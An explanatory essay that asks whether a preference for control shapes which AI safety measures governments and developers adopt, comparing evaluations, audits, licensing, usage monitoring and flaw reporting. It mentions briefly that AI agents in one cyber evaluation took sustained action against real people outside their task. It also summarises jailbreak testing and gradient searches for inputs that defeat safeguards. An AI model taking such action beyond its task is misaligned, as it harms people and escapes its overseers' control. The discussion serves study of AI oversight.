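# Does centralised control shape which AI safety measures are adopted?

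## What the question means

AI safety measures are the tests, limits and checks that people use to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some give the work to a government or a large developer, while others spread it among outside firms, researchers, local bodies and users. One claim is that people in power tend to prefer measures that leave them in charge, however strong or weak the safety case for doing so.

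Two examinations of one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, give an idea of the range. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built for the purpose. It used a version with the cyber safeguards off, which ordinary customers do not get. The institute chose to publish the outcome, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every completed run. Irregular, a private AI security company, ran its own tests on the same model and published the scores. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy hacking challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" band.

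An outside firm may depend on the developer for access, so publishing an examination isn't enough to make it open. A researcher with an ordinary account can test the public version of a model and publish the results without anyone's invitation. But the safeguards are on, so the researcher measures what the model will do for an ordinary user, whereas UK AISI measured what it can do with the safeguards off.

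### The basic terms

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what general-purpose AI can do. That limit moves, so testers need a working rule for deciding which models qualify. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes picking systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledges that this guide could miss dangerous systems.

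Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it, and try to train it to stop refusing requests. Most leading US developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download and cannot take back the copies.

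An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or will do. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was called until February 2025, listed several kinds: large question sets, trials of whether people get further with a harmful task using the model than using a search engine, and tests of models acting as agents, which plan and use tools with little supervision. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which experts spend time with a model and try to draw out dangerous abilities or get round its protections. It goes deeper than a question set but takes more staff time, so it is usually narrower in scope.

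OpenAI's safeguards include training its models to refuse some requests, monitoring use, and setting stricter limits for accounts it rates as higher risk. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model out of its limits, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the requests, ran the tests and reported the scores.

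An audit checks a developer's systems or practices against a claim or a standard. It can include evaluations, but also checks of security, record-keeping and who approved what. An independent audit is done by a body that is neither the developer nor the state. AI testing cannot yet give the assurance people expect from a financial audit. The AI Security Institute judged the science too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe.

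### Four powers

Centralised control means that a few bodies, public or private, hold the power to set a test, run it, see its results or act on them. Different bodies often hold these four powers. A company that does all its own testing is as much an example of centralised control as a ministry that insists on doing the testing itself.

*Setting the test* means deciding what to look for and what counts as a bad result. UK AISI built the Zero Energy network with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the work took five months. That much work limits who could build such a test. In 2024, the institute's stated policy was to keep the details of its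 methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results.

*Running the test* requires access to the model. Only the developer can give access to an unreleased model, or to a released one with its safeguards off. UK AISI gets this access by agreement, so it can run these tests only while developers allow it.

*Seeing the results* is a matter of degree. The AI Safety Institute said it would publish selected findings and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security material. The government, the developer and the public may therefore know different things about the same test.

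*Acting on the results* can mean giving advice, ordering a developer to fix a fault, or blocking a release. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre gave British organisations non-binding advice to revisit their risk assessments. UK AISI has never had the stronger powers. In 2024 it described itself as "not a regulator" and disclaimed responsibility for developers' release decisions, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Critics see this as a weakness. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called in *Safety first?* for statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement. IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported the institute's proposal that regulators should be able to block releases that appear unsafe. According to a personal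 blog post, *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), the US government went much further than advice in June 2026 and shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models.

UK AISI's influence over Zero Energy therefore varied by stage. It had strong influence over setting the test, conditional influence over running it, early access to the results and no veto over release. Describing the arrangement only as "centralised" would leave out most of what matters about it.

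### Central compared with what?

Whether control counts as central depends on what it is compared with. California's laws on AI auditors can look decentralised compared with federal rules, but centralised to a developer that does business in the state. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) finds the same question at levels ranging from an international agency to a single firm, which must decide whether to put an AI ethicist on each team or keep one central team of auditors. He also warns that preferences about centralisation can swing back and forth over time, and that an argument about centralisation can be a proxy for some other political fight. For example, someone who says "this belongs in Washington" may mostly dislike what California would do with it.

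In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) study centralisation at the highest level, in bodies above the state. They define it as the degree to which one global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues, and stress that it is a spectrum. World trade is towards the centralised end, under the World Trade Organization, while environmental governance is towards the other, with hundreds of treaties that often overlap.

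They draw reasons for and against centralisation from the history of such regimes, and few of those reasons depend on a preference for control. A single body carries more political weight and spares states the expense of sending experts to many forums. Separate bodies can also work at cross purposes. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as a replacement for older chemicals even though they are potent greenhouse gases, and states later had to amend it. But central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Central institutions can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one target to win over, and if the institution fails, everything it oversees fails too. Strict central rules may also drive away the powerful states whose membership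 matters most.

Some considerations count both for and against centralisation. Rich and well-staffed interests can capture a fragmented system as well as a centralised one, since they can afford to take part in every forum. Forum shopping, where a state or company takes its business to the friendliest institution, can weaken rules or get round a deadlock. Cihon and colleagues conclude that an institution's design matters more than whether it is labelled centralised, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

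Cost, speed, coordination and the risk of capture also matter for a national testing institute. Enforcement differs, because a government can compel a company on its own soil, whereas no treaty body can compel the United States. The shared issues are also alternative explanations for any central measure a government adopts. An official may prefer one well-staffed team simply because ten would cost more and there are not enough experts to fill them.

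### Five cases

The table sorts five arrangements by who holds each power. The entries for the last four describe a typical design, and a contract or statute could change any of them.

| Arrangement | Sets the test | Runs it | Sees the results | Acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI testing | The institute, with advisers it picks | The institute, if the developer gives access | The institute and the developer; the public gets a selection | The developer decides on release; government can advise and warn |
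| Company-invited evaluator | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with the developer | The evaluator, on the developer's terms | Both; the public sees what the contract allows | The developer |
| State-licensed private auditor | The state sets the standard; the auditor fills in the detail | The auditor, often at the developer's expense | The auditor and developer; the state as far as the law requires | The developer fixes faults; the state may penalise it or withdraw the auditor's licence |
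| Public flaw-reporting scheme | Whoever goes looking, within any rules of the scheme | The finder | The finder and the scheme's operator; the public if someone discloses | The developer, perhaps under public pressure |
| Filter run by the user | The user, or the filter's maker | The user | The user | The user, on that user's device only |

Only the user's filter is close to local in all four columns, and even that is doubtful. If nearly everyone runs a filter from the same two or three makers, those makers decide what counts as harmful for millions of people. The power to set the test is then central again, even though no law or contract gives it to them.

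The other measures more obviously don't fit a two-way division between centralised and decentralised control. A flaw-reporting scheme lets thousands of people search for flaws, but only the developer can repair a closed model, so the scheme decentralises discovery but not repair. A licensed auditor is a private firm working to a public standard, so a government that adopts this measure gives up running the test but keeps the power to define it. When a company invites an outside evaluator, the outsider does the work, but the developer controls access, much of the scope and the final decision. Counting every measure that involves outsiders as decentralised would therefore misclassify a good deal of company control.

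UK AISI testing is a difficult case for the claim that governments seek control. The state runs the testing but has no veto, which is the power most people would think of first.

### Adoption, deployment and effect

A safety measure is adopted when it becomes part of a law, a contract or a company's policy, and deployed when it is actually used. Whether it changes what a developer does, such as a decision to release a model, is a separate question. Evidence for one of these three is poor evidence for the others.

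A safety measure can remain adopted without being fully deployed, as UK AISI's experience in 2026 shows. In August, the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation activity only around the end of September. Also in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Britain had not repealed or renounced any measure, so a count of adopted measures would have been the same in July and late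 September, even though testing had partly stopped.

TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a White House example from late September 2026, in which AI company leaders signed voluntary commitments covering internal evaluations, independent external audits and oversight by company boards. Such commitments count as adopted if they enter company policy, whether or not an external audit has since taken place.

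Effect is the hardest of the three to establish. A tester may share its findings with a developer privately, and the developer may then delay the model, patch it or ship it unchanged without having to explain why. We can't attribute a delay to the test unless we know what the company would have done without it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and UK AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December. The published finding could help defenders and inform decisions about later models, but it came too late to affect that release.

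### The claim in four premises

The claim that a preference for control shapes which measures get adopted breaks into four parts:

1. Safety measures differ in how much control they give to the people who choose them.
2. Those people want control for its own sake, apart from any gain in safety.
3. That wish changes what they choose.
4. The resulting mix of measures differs from the mix that safety alone would select.

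Suppose a decision-maker gives each safety measure a score of S − C + λK, where S is the expected gain in safety, C is the cost, including the cost of finding experts, and K is the control that the measure gives the decision-maker. The weight λ ("lambda") is how much the decision-maker values control for its own sake. If control makes a test work better, for instance because a body that can block a release gets more cooperation, that benefit counts towards S rather than λ.

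In an invented example, a state-run test has S = 10, C = 4 and K = 5, and an open audit has S = 9, C = 2 and K = 1. When λ is 0, the audit scores 7 and the test scores 6. When λ is 0.1, the official does want control, but the audit still scores higher, 7.1 to 6.5. The official chooses the test only once λ passes 0.25. The second premise can therefore be true while the third is false, so proof that officials enjoy power would not be enough to establish the conclusion.

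Support for central measures also doesn't prove that a body wants control. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for regulators who could block releases, but it would not have held that power itself, and its case rested on the weakness of the tests. UK AISI's secrecy about its methods is also ambiguous. Its reason was the risk of manipulation, which is a good one, but an institute that simply enjoyed its privileged position would keep the same secrets. Cases where a body holds on to a power that adds nothing to safety, or gives up one it could have kept without any disadvantage, are more informative.

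The fourth premise needs a fair benchmark, which sets λ to zero and leaves budgets and expertise unchanged. If "safety alone" meant ignoring cost, every choice of a cheap measure over a slightly safer but much more expensive one would count as evidence of a desire for control. An official who did want control could also appear to care only about safety, because the state-run test in the invented example has the higher S, 10 against 9.

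The question also covers how individual choices combine into the overall mix of safety measures. A ministry may want state testing partly because it likes to be in charge, and a developer may resist it for the same reason. These preferences can cancel out, leaving roughly the measures that would have been adopted if neither party had cared about control, or the stronger party can shift the mix towards what it prefers. The outcome depends on who has leverage, and in September 2026 the companies and, if Politico's sources were right, the White House had it over UK AISI's access to American models.

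## Which safety measures need central control

A government that insists on running a safety test itself may want control, or it may simply be the body best able to run the test. Knowing how much central control each safety measure needs helps us judge whether a decision reflects a preference for control.

### Required, compatible or imposed

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner separated two claims about technology and power. The stronger claim is that a technology *requires* a particular form of authority to work, and the weaker is that it is *strongly compatible* with that form but could work under another. His clearest example of a requirement is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any government owning one has to keep it under a rigid central chain of command. His example of compatibility is solar power, whose advocates thought it suited small,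 self-governing communities but didn't claim that it required democracy.

Winner used "requires" to mean practical necessity, and he accepted that nothing is required in an absolute sense. What is necessary also depends on context. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, while the same ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. He also distinguished the conditions inside a technical system from those in the society around it. The people who handle an atom bomb need a strict hierarchy, but it doesn't follow that the whole country needs one.

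Someone may also impose central control for purposes of their own. Winner's example, taken from the historian Robert Ozanne, is a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines in the 1880s. Its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. He abandoned them after three years, but by then they had let him replace the skilled workers who ran the union, which destroyed it. In terms of the earlier formula, he accepted a high C in exchange for K.

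Winner warned that appeals to practical necessity tend to end arguments, because anyone who objects seems impractical. Claims that only the state, or only the developer, can run a safety measure therefore deserve some checking.

### What each level of access allows

Testers can examine a closed model only as far as its developer allows, so access is the most obvious place to look for a real need for central control. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorted access into levels, using terms from software testing.

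*Black-box access* means the tester can send inputs and read outputs. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also use the term when the developer turns off its filters or supplies a version of the model without refusal training, since the tester still can't see the model's internal workings.

A black-box test can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable, because a better attempt might succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one type of memory flaw in a cybersecurity benchmark. When other testers gave it a better scaffold (the tools and instructions that surround a model), it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them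 when allowed several. Building a scaffold doesn't require seeing the weights, so the improvement came from the testers' skill and not from deeper access.

*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. These probabilities let a tester estimate how often a rare, dangerous answer would appear, without asking the same question thousands of times. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own examples, can bring out abilities that refusal training has hidden. Charnock and colleagues include it in grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues reserve it for deeper levels, so two tests reported as "grey-box" may be quite different.

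*White-box access* gives testers the model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output). Testers can use the gradients to search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also look for knowledge or deception that doesn't appear in the answers. White-box testing provides the best available evidence that a danger is absent, but not proof. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model to reveal an ability without examples of that ability.

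Casper and colleagues add two variants. *De facto white-box access* lets a tester run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights. *Outside-the-box access* covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which testers need to judge the development process as well as the model.

How much access a tester should have depends on what is at stake. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more, which is compatible with that view. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access suits a model with a large jump in abilities or a release decision that depends on the result. Their scale of Access Levels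 (AL1 to AL3) is separate from the AI Assurance Levels used for audits.

None of this access has to go to a government. The main worry is that confidential information could leak. A tester who sees enough of a model's output probabilities can work out parts of its design, and an evaluator with several clients may pass one company's knowledge to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with on-site testing, temporary accounts, activity logs and non-disclosure agreements. They also suggest that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already accept outside assessments voluntarily. This argument is weak because most of those assessments have been fairly shallow.

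Being part of a government doesn't guarantee a tester good access to models. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Unless a law compels access, public and private testers are in much the same position.

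### Who does the checking in other high-risk industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They divided an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each job. They then compared the public body's share of the work with conditions in the industry, and drew from this a three-step logic for AI:

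1. *Criticality.* How badly could outsiders be hurt, and how uncertain is the risk? How costly is it to verify the developer's claims, and how sensitive is the information? If the answers are high, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. *Efficiency.* Who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply? A large number of audits that don't involve sensitive information points to private firms, since a public body would struggle to do them all.
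3. *Suitable auditors.* Who has the qualities that the first two steps call for? Public bodies can be independent and hold security clearances, but they are slow to move resources. Firms chosen by the company are flexible but have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. The company's own staff know the product best and have the most to gain from a pass.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests of AI systems for critical risks that involve sensitive information, such as threats to national security. They would leave audits of companies' governance and security, and standard black-box benchmarks, largely to private auditors under public supervision.

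The ratings in their appendix make it possible to see how well two of the conditions match what governments actually do.

| Regime | Information sensitivity | Cost of verification | Jobs the public body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | All three |
| Aircraft certification | High | High | All three |
| Medical software | Low | High | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Medium | Medium | All three |
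| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | High | Low | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Develops standards |
| Radio devices | High | Medium | Develops standards |
| Company accounts | Medium | Medium | Develops standards |
| Credit ratings | Medium | Low | Develops standards |

Secrecy is a poor guide to how much of the auditing a regulator does itself. Power-grid audits involve restricted information, and the paper counts a grid failure as catastrophic, yet the regulator leaves the collecting and judging to others. Medical software has few secrecy rules, but the US Food and Drug Administration takes part in all three jobs. For radio devices, Stein and colleagues call the audit information less sensitive in the main text but rate its sensitivity high in the appendix. The cost of verification is a better guide, since the regulator does all three jobs in both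 regimes where that cost is high and in none of the three where it is low. But there are only nine cases, and Stein and colleagues admit that their cut-offs between high, medium and low are somewhat arbitrary.

A more serious limitation is that they didn't measure whether any of these regimes works well. They assumed a regime is effective when the auditor's qualities suit the conditions. But governments designed these regimes, and some officials may have kept control of the checking because they liked having it. If so, the three-step logic, which is drawn from these regimes, partly reflects that preference, and a government that follows the logic could repeat it in good faith.

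Stein and colleagues also estimated how large a public body would have to be. They think its capacity should grow with the level of risk, the size of the industry and how concentrated the industry is in a few firms. Concentration matters because fewer developers means fewer audits, so even a slow public body can keep up. That makes state testing feasible but doesn't show that it is necessary.

One paper estimated how many auditing staff AI regulation would need by scaling up from existing US regulators to an American AI industry then worth $25 billion a year. Aviation gave 600 to 900 people, medical devices 100 to 200, and radio devices fewer than 30. Nuclear cybersecurity gave 1,250 to 2,000, even though only about 40 people do that work today, because the market they oversee is so small. The paper's overall estimate was hundreds of staff for a jurisdiction the size of the United States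 or the EU, if the risks stay high. Scaling by revenue is crude, as the paper acknowledges, because sales can double while the number of models to test stays the same.

Eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated the staff and time needed for individual tests. Looking one to three years ahead and assuming high criticality, they estimated that running standard benchmarks on a model would take one to three people for a week, while red-teaming by weapons experts would take 10 to 100 people for a month.

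### Two tests worked through

One example is a test of whether a model can give detailed help with making a biological weapon, in which the testers can retrain the model and use classified knowledge of pathogens. At the first step, every condition favours a public body, because the possible harm is enormous and its likelihood uncertain, the checking takes rare skills and deep access, and the information is secret. At the second step, there are few leading developers and therefore few tests, and governments already employ weapons specialists. At the third step, the work goes to a public body or a team it appoints, perhaps with senior staff from the developer taking part.

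An auditor can test whether a model that ranks job applicants marks women down by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name and comparing the scores. This requires only black-box access and no state secrets. The harm to a rejected applicant is real, but it is familiar and limited in scale, and a great many employers may need such an audit. These conditions suggest using private auditors who work to a public standard. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as Casper and colleagues mention.

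Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to the test cases. A thorough audit of a hiring system may therefore require looking inside the model, but that is not a reason for the state to run the audit.

Biological testing can be divided among different developers. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues apply a similar logic to the design of tests, asking first who is capable of the work and then who is suitable. They would have public bodies develop the classified white-box test, but would fund third parties to develop studies of how much a model helps people who use only unclassified information. They would also fund third parties to develop black-box tests of cyber misuse. In both third-party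 cases, they would also consider requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They caution against overestimating the need for security clearances, because a tester can learn a lot from how well a model explains laboratory methods and solves routine problems. Merlin Stein and Robert Trager worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### What each measure needs

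**Classified biological and cyber tests** need cleared staff, secure premises and specialists who know how real weapons or attacks work. Some people in private industry hold clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues think large-scale private work on classified material is difficult, and impossible for the most sensitive material. The power to compel testing is useful but not essential, since UK AISI tests by agreement. These requirements support having a central body handle the material, but they don't settle who should decide on a model's release, because that person could work from a summary.

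**Release licensing** forbids a company to release a model without permission. Private auditors can't stop an unwilling company by themselves, so someone has to hold the legal power to do it. The government's role in the testing behind the licence can vary. In the United States, both aircraft and radio devices need official approval. The Federal Aviation Administration is heavily involved at every stage of checking an aircraft, whereas private bodies collect and judge the evidence on radio devices and the government checks those bodies. An AI licence could follow either approach, and the choice would affect how much expertise the state needs and how much it has to see.

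**Usage monitoring** requires seeing what people ask a model to do. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see this across all its customers. A business that builds a product on the model can watch its own users, but it would miss someone who spread a harmful project over several products. Usage monitoring therefore needs a central body, and that body is the company that developed the model. The company needs no legal power to compel users, since it can close their accounts. It has to keep some detection rules secret so that people can't evade them, but it could still let outsiders check the system. Charnock and colleagues list error rates and direct access to the filters among the things a developer could share with evaluators. Developers can't monitor an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, because it sends nothing back to them, and this is part of the dispute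 over releasing such models.

**Organisational audits** check a company's practices rather than its model, using documents, interviews and site visits. Auditors and security professionals in other industries already have many of the skills needed. Stein and colleagues estimate that documenting a company's quality management takes one to three people two to eight weeks. Some security findings have to stay confidential, which a contract can require. A law would help if a company refused to open its records. A public body could accredit the auditors but would not need to conduct the audits.

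**Public flaw reporting** requires little more than an ordinary user account, some ingenuity and somewhere to send the report. Allowing only a few selected people to search for flaws would defeat its purpose, though a dangerous flaw may have to stay secret until the developer has fixed it. Legally protecting people who find flaws, or requiring developers to reply to them, might well make the scheme work better. A single national office for reports might save effort, but several offices could do the same job.

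**Filters run by the deployer** need access only to the deployer's own traffic. A hospital, for example, can block certain requests or answers on its own system, and it probably knows better than a regulator what its staff and patients should see. It can buy the technical skill from a supplier and impose the filter without any new law. But the filter protects nobody outside the hospital, so it can't replace a test for catastrophic misuse.

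### How much of the secrecy is a choice?

The case for central control of the most dangerous tests depends heavily on secrecy, and critics can fairly object that secrecy is often a choice. A government can classify information and then say that only its own cleared staff can do the testing, and a developer can make itself the only possible tester by calling its methods a trade secret. Companies have argued for limits on what outside testers can access. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

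The objection also applies to the three-step logic. Stein and colleagues measured information sensitivity by the strictest classification rules in government documents. An official who classified too much would therefore raise the score, which would count in favour of official control.

Some test content would be dangerous to publish, whatever anyone's motives. Charnock and colleagues note that full transcripts can reveal information about particular pathogens, ways to draw out more of a model's capabilities, or weaknesses in its safeguards. Stein and colleagues add that published questions can end up in training data, so a model may score well because it has memorised the answers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse is reassuring only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding what a model can do. Publishing the testers' best techniques would reduce that advantage.

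This reply is convincing for test questions, transcripts and working attacks. It is much less convincing for the score, the level of access, the time allowed or the identity of the tester, which outsiders need to interpret a result. The people who know the dangerous details also don't all have to work for the state, since a developer can remove the hazardous passages or show them only to evaluators with strong security. Real hazards justify limiting who sees the details, but only classified material gives a strong reason for the state to choose those people.

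Central control is therefore a practical necessity in three cases. The state has to control access to classified weapons material, a public authority has to enforce a licence, and the company that hosts a model has to monitor its customers' use. The first case depends on an earlier choice to classify the material, and the third on a choice to keep the model on the company's servers. A test built from unclassified material, like Winner's ship at the dock, needs much less authority.

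Other measures don't require a central body, but one may carry them out anyway. For example, a government may insist on using its own staff for organisational audits, unclassified biological studies or black-box cyber tests, or a developer may let nobody else test its model. Private firms can do substantial cyber work, as Irregular did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. There can still be good reasons for a central body to do the work at first. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation and healthcare learned from their access to the industry, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms.

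The first premise is right that measures differ in the control they give, but it should be changed to reflect that much of the difference comes from how people design them. A licence can rely on state laboratories or private certifiers, and using private certifiers gives officials a smaller K but still lets them block a release. A preference for control could therefore affect a measure's details even when safety alone explains why a government adopted it.

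## Why governments might prefer measures they control, and other explanations

Governments have several reasons to want control of a safety test, and some of them are good. The weight λ in the earlier formula covers only the non-safety benefits that control brings its holder, such as credit with voters, a larger department or the power to keep bad news quiet. The second premise depends on governments caring about these benefits.

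### What control brings a government

A government that runs a test sees the result before anyone else and can decide how much of it to publish. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, by Guriev and Treisman, suggests why a ruler might care about publication. In its model, dictators stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. Citizens judge this from their living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media, so dictators have reason to spend money on propaganda, censorship or winning over the elite. An outside audit that found a serious fault in an AI system the government had bought or praised would be unwelcome because it could make the government look incompetent. But the model is about dictatorships, and an elected government embarrassed by an audit has fewer ways to suppress it.

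Control can also save time. Testers who already have access to a model can warn a minister the same day, whereas a minister who hears about a danger from an outsider has to find someone to check it. Acting sooner makes people safer, so this reason doesn't count towards λ. But some officials may like being able to act without asking anyone, and they would probably also give speed as their reason.

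Research on the US Congress gives more direct evidence that overseers want to benefit from oversight themselves. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes oversight as a series of actions that serve as both symbol and signal, and finds that Congress does more of it, in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Napolio and Rezaee (2023) found that ideologically extreme legislators do a disproportionate share of on-the-record oversight, and they link this to the use of hearings for taking public positions. They tracked how each legislator's oversight changed as outside events made that legislator more or less extreme. The pattern held even for the most effective legislators, and for hearings that involved an inspector general or Congress's own auditors. A hearing can be useful and still earn credit for whoever holds it. But legislators can also earn that credit with a private auditor's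 findings, so a preference for hearings doesn't imply a preference for state-run tests.

Fear of blame can make officials want less control. If a government tested a model and could have stopped its release, voters will hold it partly responsible for any damage the model does. An official who cares only about credit and blame might therefore want to test models but not have a veto over their release. UK AISI's role is close to this, since it tests models without a veto, but its doubts about the science of testing would explain the arrangement equally well.

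### States and what they can count

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, gives a more general reason why states might like central measures. Early modern governments knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. To tax and conscript people, officials replaced local customs with permanent surnames, uniform weights, land registers and other standard systems that they could record and monitor from the centre. Scott calls the result *legibility*.

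Scott's best-known example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Villagers used forests for grazing, fodder, medicine and much else. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia recommended elm for water pumps, wheels and coffins, its leaves for feeding cattle in winter, and its boiled bark and leaves for mending bones. The state's foresters cared mainly about the timber's annual revenue, so their accounts recorded an elm as a volume of lumber or firewood. Scott makes a similar point about names in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). Local names work well for people who already know the place, but official names have to work for a stranger dealing with many places at once.

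An official comparing ten AI models is in the position of that stranger. The official can easily compare benchmark scores across developers, but would struggle to compare a nurse's report that a model gives odd advice to patients in one clinic. Legibility therefore gives officials a reason to prefer standard tests, but much less reason to run those tests themselves, because a ministry can read a standard form just as easily when a private auditor has filled it in. Scott's argument applies mainly to two of the four powers, setting the test and seeing the results.

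Scott comes closer to the second premise when he discusses *high modernism*, a strong faith that experts can redesign society along scientific lines. Many of its adherents were powerful officials. They tended to prefer huge dams, central transport hubs and cities laid out on a grid, because these both fitted their beliefs and served their political interests. But if belief and interest both favour a dam, we can't tell from the choice of a dam which of them mattered. Scott also set out to explain why certain grand schemes failed, so his cases don't show how often officials with the same interests chose something more modest.

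Scott didn't think legibility was bad in itself, since the same records made public health measures and poor relief possible. In a reply to Scott's essay on Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong used an example from late Roman times to argue that a state can't protect places it can't see. In Scott's account, disaster also requires high-modernist faith, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. He added that large companies simplify the world in much the same way when it is profitable. AI developers may therefore have similar preferences to officials.

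### Why a ruler might leave the watching to others

A well-known theory of American politics predicts that politicians will usually avoid doing the monitoring themselves. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides oversight of government agencies into two types. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress checks a sample of agencies' actions for violations. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

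The theory assumes that members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they try to claim credit and avoid blame. Magazinnik (2020) explains the rest of the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Patrols are centralised and expensive, because someone has to read the documents, commission the studies and visit the sites. Alarms shift most of that cost to interest groups. They also direct legislators towards problems that voters already care about, where there is more credit to claim. A self-interested legislator will therefore prefer alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies could be highly accountable to Congress even when it carried out few patrols.

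*Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, gives an example of each type. Yearly hearings on agency budgets are patrols. The example of an alarm is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress could then focus on a problem that others had found and documented.

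But the alarm came after people had died. Congress could still help the veterans who were waiting, whereas a government that learned about a dangerous AI model from an epidemic would be too late to prevent it. A politician who prefers alarms for most purposes could reasonably want patrols for a few catastrophic risks. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies test AI systems directly for roughly the same risks.

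An alarm is also useless if nobody responds to it. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about when individual legislators choose to step in. Similarly, a law that protects people who report flaws in AI won't achieve much if no official has the time or inclination to read the reports.

Fire-alarm oversight is weaker evidence against the second premise than it first appears, because Congress leaves most of the monitoring to others but keeps the power to hold hearings, cut budgets and change the law. A legislator who wanted power might prefer this arrangement, since it extends Congress's reach with little effort. Similarly, a government that supports open auditing but keeps a veto over AI releases may want control as much as one that runs every safety test itself.

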